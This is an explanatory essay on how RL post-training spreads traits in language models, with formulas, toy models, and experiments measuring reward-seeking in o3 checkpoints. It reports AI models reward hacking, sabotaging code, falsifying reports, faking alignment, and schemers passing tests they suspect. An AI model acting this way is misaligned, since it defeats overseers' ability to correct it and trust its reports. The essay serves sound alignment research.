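Researchers have borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to describe this process. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its connection with success. If a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and each answer either has the trait or lacks it, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s)

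Here s is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. Cov is the covariance of s and w, which is positive when answers with the trait have a higher w on average than the rest.

Suppose a model picks among four answers with equal probability. Two are correct and two are wrong. Both correct answers and one of the wrong ones begin with a polite phrase, so the phrase appears 75 percent of the time. An update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. The phrase now appears 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 80 percent of the time, although it had no effect on the grading. The same thing happened in the paper's experiment with a small artificial model, where reward depended on the quality of an action. Traits that accompanied good actions became more common, and those that accompanied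 bad ones became rarer.

A related formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how fast a behaviour spreads. It applies to GRPO, a common form of RL in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares each attempt with the average of its group. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and let g be its advantage, meaning how far its average reward exceeds that of the other attempts, in standard deviations within the group. Attempts with the behaviour then score g(1 − π) above the group's average, and the others score gπ below it. Each kind of attempt influences the update in proportion to how often it occurs. Multiplying by those shares and taking the difference gives

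dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

L is the behaviour's log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a constant that represents how fast the training recipe learns. The Beam team fitted κη to a single run. They found that a behaviour's prevalence before RL was informative, but some behaviours changed dramatically, and including the advantage made their predictions of the changes more accurate.

The factor π(1 − π) greatly slows the growth of rare behaviours. If two behaviours have the same g, the equation implies that one starting in 0.01 percent of attempts takes about 93 times as long to reach half of attempts as one starting in 1 percent. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics and therefore concentrates on the properties a model has when heavy RL begins.

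Earlier training and its inductive biases largely determine the starting value of π, while selection by reward determines g. If an honest model and a schemer earn exactly the same reward, g is zero and, under the equation, the odds between them stay the same. Which one to expect then depends on what the starting model was inclined to do.

But the formula treats behaviours as separate, while a network's behaviours share parameters, so strengthening one kind of planning may also strengthen a motive that uses it. In the Price equation, w for an answer therefore depends partly on which other answers the network treats as similar. The inductive bias sets the starting odds and also continues to affect training throughout RL.

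Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combine selection and prior tendencies in their behavioural selection model. *Physics of RL* sums up the selection part by saying that a pattern of thinking that correlates with high reward will grow during RL. In their model, the motives that score best include those of reward-seekers and schemers, as well as mixtures of narrower drives that happen to work well. Which of these appears therefore depends on how likely each was beforehand and how easily training can reach it.

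### More varied training and the general solution

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL by quantifying the training pressures responsible. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

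One such pressure may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post on which van der Weij commented in draft, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and uses a toy model to show how. The toy model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward is

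R = pu + (1 − p)v

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, u is its average reward when it does, and v is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls v the local skill, because it comes from habits that suit one environment (a type of task together with its grader) and may be of little use elsewhere.

Training can raise R by increasing p, u or v. If u is greater than v, the pressure on the log-odds of p is p(1 − p)(u − v), which has the same form as the Beam formula. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. With invented values of p = 0.01, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5, and all three quantities equally easy to learn, the log-odds of v at first rise about 83 times as fast as those of p, because the model practises its local habits in 99 attempts out of 100. If v catches up with u before p has grown much, thinking about reward no longer has an advantage,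 and the model ends up relying on habits that score well and rarely thinking about reward.

If the same amount of training is divided among 200 environments, and local habits learned in one are useless in the others, the local skill in each improves at 1/200 of its former speed. But if half of any change in p carries over to each of the other environments, p still grows about half as fast as before, because each environment also benefits from training in the other 199. At the start, p now grows slightly faster than v, and reward-seeking has a good chance of winning.

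The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail. In the toy model, this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same general pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

The post's author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic: that every attempt is one of two kinds, that the effects of different environments add linearly, and that practising local habits never makes a reward-seeker better at the task. Relaxing the last assumption would help reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker could then use the local habits too. One reader objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking only adds a layer of thought on top of the local skill, developing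 that skill further may be easier than adding the layer.

The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and is not reward-seeking. Training on varied environments favours whatever generalizes, including reading instructions carefully and trying to do what the user wants. Reward-seeking beats an honest general strategy only if it scores better or is easier to learn. Faulty graders could let it score better. If the grader marks the intended solution wrong on one task in 20, a model that always finds that solution gets 95 percent of the reward, while one that works out what the grader will accept could get all of it.

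This matters for the transfer claim because the pressure towards general solutions also makes networks useful on new tasks. A model with a separate habit for every environment would be the RL equivalent of a model that memorizes its training set. If developers broaden training to avoid this, they may favour a model that works out what the grader rewards over one with narrow habits. Such a model would generalize well but have a goal that nobody intended. It would not necessarily be a schemer, since its only goal might be a high score.

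### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Researchers usually can't identify a reward-seeker from its answers, because it gives the intended answer whenever the grader rewards it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They studied several copies (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run, which was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

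The researchers first needed two options where a model would have little reason to prefer either. They chose two ways to write Python code, a for-loop and a list comprehension, which does the same job more compactly. They then made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on its own set of invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one set, graders rewarded comprehensions while another authority, such as the developer, preferred for-loops. The other set reversed these preferences.

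The contrast between grader and developer is essential. If a model learned only that graders like comprehensions, it might start writing them because it assumed that users like them too, or because it had just read so much about them. Setting the grader against another authority forces a choice. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the other authority doesn't − rate when the preferences are reversed

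For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that followed the developer.

The gap generally grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When Højmark and colleagues set those three against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less. That makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents or more obedient to authority in general.

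The same method worked with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late one was much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

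Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose inclinations they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, or exploit flaws in a grader to score well without doing the task properly. Its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with whichever of the three it had been trained to flatter.

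The 33-point gap in an unmodified model suggests that reward-seeking is a matter of degree. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult software tests without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker can do honest work whenever it predicts that honest work will score best.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Carlsmith's categories do. They count any model that bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that seeks approval to gain power later is a schemer, but one that wants approval for its own sake is not. Both would have a large grader gap, so the experiment shows that reward-seeking grew during this run, but not whether scheming did.

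### Reward need not become the goal

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner argued that reward is not generally what a trained agent aims at. Reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust parameters. It strengthens the computations that led to an action, which may never have involved any idea of reward. If someone rewards an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, the agent may acquire the goal of putting rubbish in bins, or only the habit. Whether it comes to aim at reward itself depends on which computations were there to strengthen.

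The CoinRun agents earned reward in training by learning to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Physics of RL* likewise allows that a model could earn high reward without representing reward at all, in the extreme case by memorizing a good action for every training situation.

The o3 results weaken the expectation that models will rarely aim at reward, but they don't refute this view of how reward works, because the mechanism Turner describes can itself produce reward-seeking. A language model is trained on text about graders and benchmarks before RL begins, so its reasoning may occasionally turn to how its work will be graded. If such reasoning precedes higher scores, training strengthens it.

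Højmark and colleagues describe a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. They also cite two findings reported by Anthropic. A monitor of internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour. Such awareness gives RL something to strengthen, although a model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

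A language model may still act on ordinary habits most of the time. Another reader of *Physics of RL* noted that discussions of reward-seeking often combine the question of whether a model plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence or as a fixed part of the world. The reader imagined a health app that rewards an AI for its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Both kinds of planner would be disastrous in this example. One that took the scoring rule as fixed might force the user to exercise forever, while one that saw the reward signal as something it could influence might seize control of it.

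### What learning to cheat does to the rest of a model

A model that learns to exploit graders might also misbehave in other ways, as models fine-tuned on insecure code did. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test of this. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, sabotage code and pretend to be aligned, although the reward did not require any of this.

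After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on longer agentic tasks. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared. The broader misalignment therefore depended less on the cheating itself than on what cheating implied about the kind of model that would do it. The pretence of alignment makes this the closest of these results to scheming, but the pretence arose as a side effect of learning to cheat, not because it had earned more reward.

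A later Anthropic study had a much narrower result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, readily hacked and cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

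In the fine-tuning experiments with bad medical advice, models learned the narrow solution only when researchers added a penalty. Hacker Opus learned a fairly narrow one, perhaps because the presence of a grader is a natural condition that models already recognize. Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that the model sees cheating as a way to pass its training and so has no reason to think of itself as a villain. This would fit the November 2025 result, in which giving the model permission to cheat removed most of the harm.

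Hacker Opus behaved worse when it believed that someone was grading it, which is almost the reverse of scheming. Showing a model a grader and watching for misbehaviour might therefore reveal a reward-seeker of this kind, but a schemer would pass the test.

The essay also describes a theory from the writer Nostalgebraist about which effects of RL spread. Reflexes, such as a clickbait style of writing, need no thought and appear everywhere, even after a user complains. Multi-step plans, such as breaking into a website to pass a benchmark, appear only where they help, because the model must work out that the plan serves its current aim. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead emphasized that models can hack an automatic checker but can only use flattery when judged by a person or a detailed marking guide, and that they may recognize which kind of judge they face.

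If Nostalgebraist is right, the fact that a model's reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use does not mean its scheming will too. But a schemer plans for a goal beyond the graded task, so the theory is less reassuring once a model has such a goal. The evidence for the theory comes partly from everyday experience with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, and that experience can't show what they would do with a real chance to gain power.

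RL can also spread good traits. OpenAI wrote realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects that tested honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. It added a small amount of these conversations to a realistic RL run and found evidence that the traits generalized.

### From seeking reward to scheming

*Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, because a model that wants to stop training from changing its goals has to think about what training rewards. On this view, the pressures that spread reward-seeking also spread an ability that such a model needs. One reader doubted that the condition is necessary, since a model with any slightly wrong goal might deceive people as part of a good general strategy. Another replied that such a model might go undetected but would not be guarding its goals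 against training. The second reader conceded that a model that only fears failing an evaluation before release could behave well in tests without thinking about reward.

Reward-seeking is far from sufficient for scheming, even if it is necessary. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* distinguishes instrumental reward-seeking, in which a model decides to please its overseers now so that it can accomplish something else later. According to the paper, this kind gives the strongest reason to expect a reward-seeker to resist correction during training. A terminal reward-seeker, which wants reward for its own sake, has no later aim to protect.

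Reward itself does little to favour one kind of model over the other. If both do whatever the grader rewards, neither has an advantage, so g is zero. The instrumental kind has to reason more, which a penalty on long answers would discourage. But a model that already had a long-term goal before RL might need only to learn that high scores serve that goal. Neither the o3 experiment nor the toy model measures how common such goals are in the starting model.

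Both kinds may also be hard to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour might change only a reward-seeker's beliefs about what earns reward, not its motive. In principle, a choice between a higher score now and a chance at power later would distinguish the two. A terminal reward-seeker would choose the score, while a schemer would choose the chance at power if it were good enough. But a schemer that suspected a test would also choose the score.
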